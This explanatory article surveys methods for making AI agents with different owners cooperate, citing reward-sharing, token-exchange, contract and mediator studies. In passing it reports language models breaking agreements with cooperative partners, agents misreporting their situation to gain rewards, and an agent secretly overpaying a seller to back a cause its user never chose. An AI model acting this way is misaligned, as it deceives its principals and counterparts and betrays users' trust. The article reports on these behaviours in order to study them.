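| The first gathers 2 more | 12, 8, 6, 4 | 4 | 7.5 | 12 |
| All give everything to the first | 28, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 7 | 28 |

In one version of the experiment, the agents evolved over 50,000 generations. A small network of logic gates controlled each agent. Random mutations changed the networks between generations, and agents with higher scores had more offspring. The four agents started in the corners of a 16-by-16-square room full of food and had 100 steps to gather it. They could see only what was directly in front of them, but they could hear each other's beeps. Some groups consisted of four copies of the same agent, a setup Schossau and colleagues call group-level selection. Others consisted of four agents drawn at random from a population of 100.

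In the other version, the agents used Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the reward it expects from each move in each situation, and updates the table as it gains experience. The room had only 8 by 8 squares, and the agents could see all of it. In some runs, one learner controlled all four agents, using a single table that covered the 256 possible combinations of their moves. In others, each agent had its own table.

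Schossau and colleagues repeated each experiment 40 times. Groups of copies gathered the most food when their score was the minimum or the mean, with no significant difference between the two, and the minimum gave them nearly equal shares. Under the maximum, one agent usually ended up with most of the food. The Q-learning results were similar, and agents controlled by a single table gathered more food than agents with separate tables under all three scores. The article attributes more even shares to "decentralized (group-level)" control but elsewhere uses "group-level" for a single table, so it is unclear which kind of control produced them.

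These results are good evidence that rewarding agents by the group minimum can even out shares without reducing the total, but not that it works better than rewarding them selfishly. According to the article's summary, fair-minded agents did better individually than purely selfish ones, but in the main text no agent is rewarded for its own food alone. A second task, in which agents cross an intersection, uses the same three group scores.

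The best results also came from four copies of one agent or four agents sharing a single table, which are more like a fleet with one operator than agents with different owners. Agents drawn at random or with separate tables are closer to agents that serve different people, and they gathered less food.

Schossau and colleagues leave open whether the method works when some agents are selfish, which matters most if each user can choose their own agent. Suppose a selfish agent takes 16 pieces of food and the other three get 4 each. The three are scored on the minimum, 4, while the selfish agent learns from its own 16 and has no reason to stop. The minimum can also fail when agents cannot help the weakest. If one car breaks down, its result stays poor whatever the others do, so they can no longer learn from the score which of their choices were good.

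### How much reward must agents share?

A developer can score each agent on a mix of its own result and other agents' results, instead of giving them all the same score. OpenAI did this for a team of agents that played the video game *Dota 2*, using a setting called "team spirit" that changed during training. Schossau and colleagues object that the experimenter has to find the right schedule for changing the mix on each new problem. But in simple games, developers can calculate how much weight others' results need.

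With reward sharing, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, call s the agent's self-interest. With n players, an agent's reward after sharing is:

s × its own reward + (1 − s) / (n − 1) × the sum of the others' rewards

In a public goods game with multiplier k, contributing one unit costs the contributor 1 and returns k/n to every player, including the contributor. The contributor's own reward therefore changes by k/n − 1, and it keeps a share s of that change. Each of the n − 1 other players gains k/n and passes on a fraction (1 − s) / (n − 1) of it, which adds up to (1 − s) × k/n. The total effect on the contributor is:

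s × (k/n − 1) + (1 − s) × k/n = k/n − s

An agent therefore does better by contributing if s is below k/n, and equally well either way if s equals k/n. With four players and a doubled pot, the threshold is one half. Suppose all four agents keep 40% of their rewards. If they all contribute, each still ends up with 2, because it receives as much as it gives away. If one free-rides, it gets 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.9, so it would have done better by contributing.

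With 64 players, the threshold falls to 2/64, or about 3%, so each agent would have to give away about 97% of its reward. This is nearly the same as pooling all rewards and dividing them equally. Raising the multiplier to 32 would bring the threshold back to one half.

### Sharing with the right agents

Equal shares are often wasteful, because an agent may be rewarding others who can't help it. In *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent promise different shares of its reward to different agents. They look for an arrangement that makes cooperation the best choice for every agent, whatever the others do. The minimal such arrangement maximizes the smallest share that any agent keeps of its own reward.

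Suppose three agents form a ring, and each can give up 1 unit of reward so that the next one gains 3. If each agent shares part of its reward equally between the other two, an agent that helps gets back only half of what its neighbour gives away, so helping benefits it only if each agent keeps less than 60% of its reward. If each agent shares only with the one that can help it, they can all keep up to 75%. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for larger groups. In a ring of 64, the limit falls to about 4.5% with equal sharing but stays at 75% with targeted sharing.

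Targeting does not help in the public goods game, because each contribution benefits everyone equally. In general, the share that agents can keep stays steady as the group grows if they mostly affect a few neighbours, but falls towards zero if everyone affects everyone. Two emergency departments that send ambulances to each other are closer to the ring, while a busy online service is closer to the public goods game, because each request slightly delays many strangers.

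Reward sharing also requires binding agreements and a common currency that all the agents value equally. Money might work for parcel deliveries but is unlikely to work for hospital beds. Even with both, joining is not always in an agent's interest, as Willis and colleagues show with the game of Chicken. Each player gets 3 if both give way, but a player who stands firm while the other gives way gets 4. A player who expects the other to give way would therefore lose by agreeing to share.

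Equal sharing also doesn't settle who should do what. In the collective-risk dilemma with four players, where two contributions are enough, agents that pooled all their rewards would have no conflict, because they would all want exactly two of them to contribute. But they would still have to coordinate on which two.

### Agents that learn to share

In games too complicated for a formula, Willis and colleagues estimated the threshold by training agents. They first let the agents learn selfishly, then made them share more and more until the group's total was near its maximum. Each stage lasted 9,000 games, and they repeated the process with five sets of agents.

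In Commons Harvest, agents gather apples, which regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. A patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Groups of up to four agents that learned selfishly left enough apples to regrow, but groups of five or more quickly ate everything. Groups of seven overcame this problem when each agent kept about 29% of its reward and shared the rest. They gathered 540 apples on average, compared with 295 when each agent kept 33%. At 29%, an agent's own apple counts two and a half times as much to it as another agent's apple.

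In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents stop gathering and clean a polluted river. The best results came when each agent kept about 25% of its reward and shared the rest, so that an apple it gathered counted twice as much to it as one gathered by another agent. In one recording from before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start, then left as soon as apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full-time. It gathered no apples but received part of the reward for the apples others gathered.

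In both games, agents did better when they shared just enough than when they pooled everything. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily tell which of its actions were useful if its own result still counts for more than the others'. Similarly, the cars in Ingolstadt did worse when they counted too much of the delay they caused. But the apple gatherers did not learn to coordinate well by sharing. Even after training, seven of them together gathered fewer apples than one agent had alone.

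Sharing did not improve results in a third game, because the game was not a social dilemma. Agents could eat red mushrooms, which benefited only themselves, or green ones, which benefited everyone. Eating either kind made more of it grow. Green mushrooms were the better choice even for a selfish agent, because it would also benefit when others later ate the new ones. Agents discovered this when they started alone and others joined gradually, but not when they learned in a full group from the start.

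### Tokens of thanks

Agents can also reward or penalise one another while they learn. In one such method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), they do this by sending tokens. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe an extended version of a method they first presented in 2022. After every move, the agents follow four steps:

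1. Each agent checks whether it is doing at least as well as it expected.
2. If so, it sends its neighbours a token, which normally counts as a reward of 1.
3. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and checks whether it is now doing at least as well as it expected. If so, it replies with 1, and if not, with −1.
4. Each agent learns from its own reward plus the highest token and the lowest reply it received.

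In Coin, for example, which is one of the test games, two agents of different colours collect coins. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Suppose neither agent expected to gain or lose anything. The table shows what the first agent learns from for each action it could take.

| First agent's choice | Own reward | Token received | Reply received | Total |
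|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a coin of its own colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaves the other agent's coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Takes the other agent's coin | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The size of the token matters. If it were 0.25, taking the other agent's coin would earn 0.75, compared with 0.5 for leaving it. If it were 2, it would fully compensate the other agent for its loss, so that agent would accept having its coin taken.

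Phan and colleagues saw both problems in tests with four agents, where a token of 1 worked best. With smaller tokens, agents took one another's coins more often, and with larger ones, a single agent often bribed the rest to stay away. In a version of the apple game with 12 agents, agents gained more from thanking one another than from gathering apples when tokens were larger than 2.

In both versions of Coin, agents using MATE with a token of 1 cooperated more than agents using earlier methods. In the apple game, several methods worked about equally well with six agents. With 12 agents, cooperation declined over time under most of the other methods, but not under MATE.

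Phan and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent ignores some or all of the protocol. In Coin with four agents, this lowered the group's total, but the total stayed above that of ordinary selfish learners. In the apple game with 12 agents, it made no difference. These results cover whole groups, so they don't show whether the agent that broke the rules gained by it. An agent gives up nothing when it sends a token, because tokens are only numbers in a training program. If users had to pay one another, someone would have to supply the money.

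### When the stakes change

A fixed token can stop working when rewards become larger or smaller. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. MATE makes cooperation the better choice if the token is at least 1. If all the losses were ten times as large, the token would have to be at least 10, even though the dilemma is the same.

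Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE) does not use a fixed token. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and replies with the difference. The agent adds the lowest reply to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

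Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly exploits the other. The exploiter reports a reward of 0, and the victim, whose average reward is −3, replies with the difference, −3. The exploiter then learns from a reward of −3 instead of 0, and the victim from 0 instead of −3. If both cooperate, the difference is 0 and each learns from its own reward of −1. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does. If all the losses are ten times larger, the differences are too, and the method needs no adjustment.

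The penalty takes time to build up. After long cooperation between the two agents, a single betrayal leaves the victim's average close to −1, so the exploiter learns from a value of about −1, nearly the same as if it had cooperated.

DRIVE resembles the weakest-member method. An agent with reward u adds to it the lowest average reward among its neighbours minus u. Its own reward cancels out, so before any adjustment for reports from other agents, it learns from the average reward of its worst-off neighbour. Unlike the incentive from equal sharing, this penalty does not weaken as the group grows. But it can penalise an agent whose success harms no one. If a car's reward is minus its travel time in minutes, a car with a 10-minute trip would learn from −60 instead of −10 when a neighbour's trips average an hour, even if it never delayed that neighbour. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that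 their analysis assumes agents of the same kind.

The researchers tested DRIVE in the prisoner's dilemma, in Coin and in the apple game with 12 agents, and ran each experiment 20 times. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in Coin and the apple game. The researchers then changed the rewards during training, for example by raising them steadily to five times their original size. Steady and sudden changes hardly affected DRIVE. When rewards moved up and down, cooperation under DRIVE dipped as the rewards approached zero and then recovered. MATE worked in only one combination of game and type of reward change, and sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives to cooperate. All these changes affected every agent equally, so the tests do not cover the more awkward case in which one user's needs suddenly become more urgent than everyone else's.

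DRIVE also depends on honest reports. An agent that claims to be worse off than it is raises its own training reward and lowers its neighbour's, much as an agent could exaggerate its user's symptoms to get a hospital bed. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter that never reports its reward gets no reply and keeps its reward of 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange, but its victim would go on losing 3 until it learned to stop cooperating.

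### A trained cooperator among selfish agents

These methods change what an agent learns from without changing what its user gets. An agent trained with reward sharing may leave apples for others because it received part of the reward for the apples they collected during training. Its user gets none of the apples it leaves unless the users have a binding agreement to share.

Willis and colleagues mixed agents that had learned to share in Commons Harvest with selfish ones in every possible proportion. Each additional cooperator raised the group's total, but an agent always did better by being selfish, however many of the others cooperated.

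In the four-player public goods game, an agent trained always to contribute gets 0.5 if the other three are selfish, while they get 1.5 each. Its user would have got 1 with a selfish agent, and may well switch. Developers who want to keep their customers would then have little reason to train cooperative agents. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) raises a similar concern that if aggressive agents succeed, competitive pressure could push groups of agents towards poor outcomes. In Willis and colleagues' simulations of language-model agents, large groups became mostly selfish when users copied whoever did better.

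An agent that stops contributing when others do not would lose only 0.5, in the first round. MATE and DRIVE do not by themselves protect agents this way after training. Under both methods, agents retaliate by lowering another agent's training reward, which has no effect if that agent has stopped learning or its developer ignores the signal.

The experiments with these methods all used small learning programs in simple games. Willis and colleagues say that research on making language-model agents cooperate is still at an early stage, and Schossau and colleagues suggest testing the weakest-member score on groups of such agents. The technical problems may be easier to solve than the commercial one, which is that no developer controls how its competitors train their agents.

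A company that runs most of the agents in a system may have a selfish reason to make them cooperate, as with large fleets of self-driving cars. Suppose 64 agents play the public goods game with a doubled pot, and one company wants to maximize its own customers' total. Each unit that one of its agents contributes returns 2/64 of a unit to every user, so contributing raises its customers' total if it has more than 32 customers. If it has 40 and the other 24 agents are selfish, its customers get 1.25 each, compared with 1 if nobody contributed. But the other 24 users get 2.25 each, so the company's customers would have good reason to leave.

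## Which rules and institutions can make agents with different owners cooperate?

An agent that cares only about its own user will still cooperate if cooperating benefits that user. Road tolls and queue fees can make cooperation the better choice, but they need an operator who controls the road or the queue. Agents may also cooperate because they will meet again, because they have signed a contract, or because a third party decides for them. Unlike reward sharing in training, these arrangements do not require developers to trust how their competitors train their agents.

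### Meeting the same agent again

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. In a single round, an agent gets 1 more by defecting (not cooperating), whatever the other does.

Suppose that after each round there is a chance d of another, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. An agent that defects gains an extra 1 in that round but gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d / (1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if d / (1 − d) is at least 1, which means d must be at least one half. If d is 0.8, a defector can expect four more rounds, so on average it gives up 4 to gain 1.

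The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in that round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then also defect in the round before, since doing so could not make the last round any worse, and so on back to the first.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repetition and three other mechanisms on six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and were told to maximise their own points. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 when they played the same players repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round and a record of the last three.

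*CoopEval* then simulated users who switch to models that earn more. This switching lowered the average to 0.02 in single-round games but raised it to 0.99 in repeated games, probably because models that cheated lost their partners' cooperation. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, selfish agents spread through groups of 64 when users copied more successful users. The two results are compatible, since the games in *CoopEval* had only two or three players.

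In large groups, mistakes are more likely to set off retaliation. Suppose everyone in a public goods game stops contributing for good as soon as one agent keeps its unit. With 64 players and a doubled pot, a free-rider gains about 0.97 units in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat deters free-riding about as strongly as in the prisoner's dilemma. But it also punishes everyone else, even when the agent failed to contribute by mistake. If each agent makes this mistake in 1% of rounds, cooperation ends after about 25 rounds on average in a group of 4, but after only about 2 in a group of 64. A more forgiving rule would let cooperation continue after mistakes, but some free-riders would go unpunished.

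### Reputation among strangers

If agents change partners every round, an agent that is cheated may never get a chance to retaliate, so later partners have to do it. Suppose d is 0.8 and each later partner has a chance q of knowing about the cheating, in which case it refuses to cooperate. An agent that always defects gets 3 from a partner that doesn't know and 1 from a partner that does, while an honest agent gets 2. The defector therefore gains 1 in the first round and loses an average of 2q − 1 in each of the four later rounds it can expect. It would do as well by being honest only if 4 × (2q − 1) is at least 1, which means at least 62.5% of later partners must know. If half or fewer know, it does better by cheating however long the game continues.

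Anonymity keeps q low. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. A user whose agent has a bad reputation could start another. For reputation to matter, an agent's record would have to be tied to the user or company behind it, or others would have to distrust every new agent, including honest ones.

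The models in *CoopEval* did poorly even with reliable records. When they changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent choices, they averaged only 0.32. In theory, they needed more information, because if agent A cheats and B later refuses to cooperate with A, a third agent that sees only B's refusal may mistake B for the cheat. But models that also saw the history of their partners' earlier partners did no better, averaging 0.23.

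Tewolde and colleagues suspect that long histories confuse the models. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation did little to win cooperation. People may handle reputation better. A 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, which Tewolde and colleagues cite, suggests that people give more when a third party repays them than when the person they helped does, although it tested a somewhat different form of reputation.

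### Favours owed

Agents can also keep track of favours. Brooks, Powers and Borg (2020), in *A mechanism to promote social behaviour in household load balancing*, simulated 96 households that share a local electricity supply. Each household wants to run appliances in four particular hours of the day, and at most 16 households can do so in the same hour. The system first assigns hourly slots at random, and the households' agents then swap them. The households need 384 slots in total, exactly as many as the day has, so swaps change who gets which hour but not the load on the grid.

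Suppose household A wants the 6 p.m. slot, which B holds but does not need, and can offer only the 3 a.m. slot, which B does not need either. The swap would help A without hurting B. If B's agent is selfish, it refuses because its user gains nothing. If it is "social", it accepts if A has done it a favour before, and A then owes it a favour. Brooks and colleagues also tested social agents that kept no record of favours and accepted every harmless swap.

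When all the agents were social and kept no record of favours, they satisfied about 91% of preferences on the first day, the most possible, provided they could make enough swaps. Agents that kept a record needed about 100 days, because they owed one another nothing at first and had to build up favours through swaps that suited both sides. Selfish agents consistently did worse than either.

The record mattered when the population began with equal numbers of selfish and social agents, and agents could copy others who were more satisfied. Without a record, selfish agents accepted favours and returned none, and in many settings they still made up about half the population after 500 days. With a record, they could not get these favours and almost disappeared. However, average satisfaction at the end was only slightly higher with a record than without one.

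This is an easy case for cooperation because an agent doing a favour never gives up an hour it wants, whereas a learner who gives up an early driving test usually loses something. The agents also have to recognise each other and interact for months, which is more realistic for neighbours than for strangers on a booking site.

### Contracts that pay for cooperation

A contract can make agents cooperate even if they never meet again. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents agree in advance to pay one another for certain actions. In their first example, a prisoner's dilemma with losses instead of gains, the contract requires a player who defects to pay the other 1.5.

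| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 0 and −3 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

With the contract, a player does 0.5 better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would be enough. Both players want to sign, since without a contract they would both defect and lose 2 each. They have to agree before the game, because if they could only make voluntary gifts afterwards, neither would have a reason to pay.

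Payments can also reward work that benefits only others. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans the river. A selfish agent would not promise to clean for nothing, but it will clean if the others pay it for each piece of waste it removes. Willis and colleagues add that contracts that prescribe actions can be laborious to write, because they may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation.

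Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one game, cars block an ambulance that loses 100 for every moment of delay, while each car loses 1. Under a contract, the ambulance can offer to pay the cars to stay behind it. Agents with contracts earned more in total than selfish learners without them in every case except the apple game with two agents, who had enough room to stay out of each other's way. In the harder games, the agents often settled on poor contracts unless they had first practised under random ones.

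In theory, if one agent proposes the contract and all actions are visible, self-interested agents always agree on a contract that maximizes their total payoff. But the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could demand a signing fee of 1. The other player would then lose 2, as it would have without a contract, and the proposer would lose nothing. A cap on payments would be fairer but could rule out some useful contracts. If several agents can make proposals, the guarantee no longer holds. Enforcing the contract also requires knowing who defected, which is hard if thousands of anonymous agents slow down the same service.

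Contracts had the best average in *CoopEval*, at 0.80. Each model proposed a contract, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect only if everyone accepted it. The gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice". A user whose agent is a weaker negotiator may therefore get little of the group's gain from a contract.

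In all these experiments, the software made the payments automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were free to break their agreements. Two language models negotiated a catering contract, then made payments and deliveries over several weeks while prices changed and food spoiled. The models broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of runs, even when the contract was easy to keep. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but the agents also earned significantly less.

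The models had trouble writing good contracts too. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of nine model pairings agreed on terms that benefited both sides. The models also left out clauses for what should happen if something went wrong, unless the researchers told them to add some.

Wyse and colleagues tested two ways of enforcing agreements between agents. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, paying for each move with a chip of the matching colour, and each starts with chips of only one colour. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but a player who has what it needs may break its promise. In one version, software turns the agreement into code and transfers the chips automatically. In another, a separate language model reads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it. Wyse and colleagues find that contracts the players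 negotiate can improve cooperation beyond ordinary trading. A model that reads ordinary language would suit many more agreements than fixed code, but both sides have to trust its interpretation.

### Letting a mediator decide

A mediator announces a rule in advance and then chooses for every agent that delegates to it. In the first prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the one that delegates if the other doesn't. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own. If the other agent chooses for itself, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better, even if the agents play only once and make no payments.

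In *CoopEval*, models that could propose and vote for such mediators averaged 0.70, and 1.00 after users switched to more successful models. The older GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 because it often failed to delegate. Some models also proposed rules that gave players a reason not to delegate, and this happened more often in the three-player game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a larger group, a mediator must choose between giving players a reason to stay out and letting one player block cooperation. Suppose three of the four players in the public goods game delegate and the fourth keeps its unit. If the mediator contributes for its three members, they get 1.5 each and the outsider gets 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by joining. Another member would then gain by leaving, getting 2 instead of 1.5. If the mediator refuses to contribute unless all four join, nobody wants to stay out, but a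 single stubborn or faulty agent leaves everyone with 1.

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, say that punishing agents that do not delegate to a mediator tends to harm everyone. Their mediator instead tries to improve results for the agents that delegate to it without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased social welfare in random games, a simulated restaurant recommendation service and a social dilemma with learning agents. When the mediator misjudged what those agents wanted, welfare fell back towards its original level but not below it.

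Members also need to stay long enough for the mediator to act on their behalf. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents can join for a fixed number of steps, during which a learning mediator tries to maximise their total reward. This total excludes outsiders, so the mediator could increase it at their expense, as a small fleet of self-driving cars can save time by delaying human drivers.

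### When cooperation costs more than it is worth

An authority can reward agents that cooperate or punish those that do not, but this takes money. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this spending. In one of the paper's games, a cooperator bears a cost to give another player a larger benefit. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, each act of cooperation has a net value of 1. In a large population, the authority must then give each cooperator a reward of about 1 to make cooperating worthwhile. If some of the money goes on administration, the authority must spend more than this per cooperator.

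| Share of spending that reaches cooperators | Spending per cooperator | Lost to administration | Net gain per cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Only the cost of administering rewards reduces social welfare, because the cooperator gains what the authority pays in rewards. If less than half of the spending reaches cooperators, the administrative cost of making cooperation profitable for them exceeds the social benefit of their cooperation.

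An authority that wants as much cooperation as possible can also spend too much. In the model, a higher reward always makes cooperation slightly more common. But if agents readily copy others who earn more, nearly everyone cooperates once the reward is just above the amount needed. With 80% of the money reaching cooperators, raising spending from 1.25 to 3 per cooperator would bring little extra cooperation and reduce the net gain from 0.75 to 0.4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when agents respond strongly to payoffs and some of the money is lost, the best incentive is either zero or close to the minimum that makes cooperation worthwhile.

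Punishment usually did worse than rewards in their model, because the authority pays to impose it and the punished player loses as well. The best amount of punishment was often zero. To find a case where some punishment was worthwhile, they used a benefit 25 times as large as the cost of cooperating. This comparison probably understates the value of punishment, since it counts only the periods when some players cooperate and others defect. Once everyone cooperates, threatening punishment costs nothing, but the authority must keep paying rewards. Tolls and entry fees differ from these punishments because someone receives the money.

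In a second model, *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), players on a grid could also reward or punish their neighbours by giving up some of their own payoff. Punishing defectors increased cooperation most, but rewarding cooperators did more for welfare. The authority achieved little by paying players who only cooperated, and more by paying those who also rewarded or punished others. When it penalised the players who punished defectors, cooperation almost disappeared. A platform that stops agents from refusing to deal with known cheats could similarly undermine cooperation if it does not act against the cheats itself.

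The authority's choices mattered only when players could reward or punish effectively. If a player had to spend 0.6 to change a neighbour's payoff by 1, cooperation died out under every policy. If the same 0.6 changed it by 3, some cooperation survived under the better policies.

### Rules that remove the race

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to change how a service hands out places. Suppose ten agents want the same driving test slot, which is worth £100 to each of their users, and an agent's chance of getting it is proportional to the number of requests it sends. Each request costs a little in computing. If all ten spend £9 on requests, each has a 10% chance, worth £10, and is left with £1 on average. If one agent spent £8 or £10 instead, it would be left with slightly less, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Together the agents spend £90 competing for a slot worth £100.

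A lottery with one entry per person gives each of them the same 10% chance without the £90. Extra requests and faster programs no longer help. A draw also separates agents that reason alike, just as different random numbers spread agents across two servers.

But a lottery ignores how much people need the place. If 90 people who value the test at only £10 also enter because entry is free, the average value to the winner falls from £100 to £19. This would be a serious flaw in health care, so a hospital could reasonably draw lots only among patients with about the same need.

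Batch allocation, in which a service collects requests for an hour or a day and then decides on them together, also removes the advantage of speed and can produce better matches. Suppose one learner can take a test on Monday or Tuesday and another only on Monday. If the flexible learner's agent arrives first and takes the only Monday slot, the other learner gets nothing. A service that considers both requests together can give the flexible learner Tuesday and the other Monday. However, an agent might falsely claim that its user is free only on Monday to secure that day. Batching also doesn't work for a slot that becomes free an hour before the test, which cannot wait for the next day's batch.

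Lotteries and batches both fail if one user can pose as many. An agent that enters a lottery under five names against nine honest rivals has 5 chances in 14, or 36%, instead of 10%. If the others do the same, agents compete to register more names instead of competing to be faster. Preventing this requires a limit per verified person or company, however many agents it runs. A limit per internet address would not work, since the crawlers that overloaded SourceHut used tens of thousands of addresses.

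Limits on how much each agent may take can solve some social dilemmas on their own. In the common-pool game where four agents share a stock of 16, a limit of 2 per agent lets the stock grow back every time, even if all four are selfish. Whoever sets the limit has to know how much agents can take without depleting the stock, and in a real service this amount may change from hour to hour.

Checking identity only at booking is not enough, since resellers of British driving tests booked under real learners' licence numbers. To stop resale, a service has to make places hard to transfer, but that also prevents harmless swaps like those that helped the households in Brooks and colleagues' simulation. The service could allow direct swaps between verified users while banning sales, though people could still pay each other privately. It is unclear how much Britain's new booking limits have helped.

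| Mechanism | What it needs | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Lasting identity, memory and no known last round | Language models averaged 0.59 in tests by Tewolde and colleagues | One mistake can end cooperation in a large group |
| Reputation | Shared, reliable records that follow the user | Language models averaged 0.23 to 0.32 in the same tests | New names erase bad records, and models used the records poorly |
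| Record of favours | Lasting identity and frequent exchanges | Selfish agents nearly disappeared in a simulation by Brooks and colleagues | Tested only with favours that cost the giver nothing |
| Binding contracts | Visible actions, payments and enforcement | Higher totals for learning agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' games, and an average of 0.80 for language models | One side may take most of the gain, and models often break contracts that nobody enforces |
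| Mediator | A trusted third party with a public rule | Language models averaged 0.70 | Outsiders can free-ride, or their refusal can hurt everyone |
| Rewards and penalties | An authority with money and a way to identify cooperators | Mathematical models of when incentives are worth their cost | Maximising cooperation can reduce welfare |
| Lottery | One entry per person | Calculation only | Ignores differences in need |
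| Batch allocation | Time to collect requests | Calculation only | Delays urgent places and rewards false claims about availability |
| Limit per verified person | Identity checks at booking and at use | British driving-test rules, with unclear results | Can block useful swaps as well as resale |

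## Should an agent hold back for people it does not serve?

Many services have no effective limit on how much each person can take, so developers have to decide how far an agent should consider people other than its user. Supporters of loyalty want the agent to serve only its user. Supporters of restraint want it to hold back when others would lose more than its user would gain. Supporters of a division of labour want agents to be loyal within rules, and expect the rules to protect everyone else.

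Suppose a patient needs to see a specialist but doesn't yet know which days they will be free. Their agent could hold five appointments and release four the evening before. This flexibility is worth £30 to the patient. Each late release costs other patients £20 on average, because some released appointments go unused, so holding five instead of one costs others £80. The table shows how the patient fares compared with a clinic where every agent holds one appointment.

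| The patient's agent holds | Other agents hold one | Other agents hold five |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −£80 |
| Five | +£30 | −£50 |

The patient is £30 better off if their agent holds five appointments, whatever the other agents do, but if every agent holds five, every patient loses £50. This is a social dilemma, and the clinic has no rule against holding five appointments.

### The case for loyalty

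People who delegate a decision can't check every step, so they need to know that the agent is acting in their interest. An agent that holds only one appointment without telling its user gives up £30 of the user's benefit for the sake of strangers. The user may never find out, and can't tell this agent from one that holds back because its developer has a deal with the clinic.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) describe an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two sellers with identical products and picks the more expensive one because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the agent's training. The user gets the phonograph within budget but has unknowingly paid for someone else's cause. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

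*AI loyalty* (2020) warns that many AI systems subtly benefit their creators or funders at users' expense. It calls a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises such conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts users' interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty of loyalty on the developer and says the developer can breach it without harming any user. By the same reasoning, secretly holding back would be wrong even if the user turned out not to need the other four appointments.

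### What the law asks of human agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules for agents, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An agent must act "loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". The agent must not accept benefits from third parties in connection with the work, or use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. For example, an agent who receives $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000 cannot keep the remaining $1,000.

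A client can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties. The agent must first disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the client's decision, and must act fairly and in good faith. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the client could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A patient has probably given such consent if they learn that holding one appointment may mean rebooking and agree to it. A vague line in an app's terms of service about the public interest probably wouldn't be enough.

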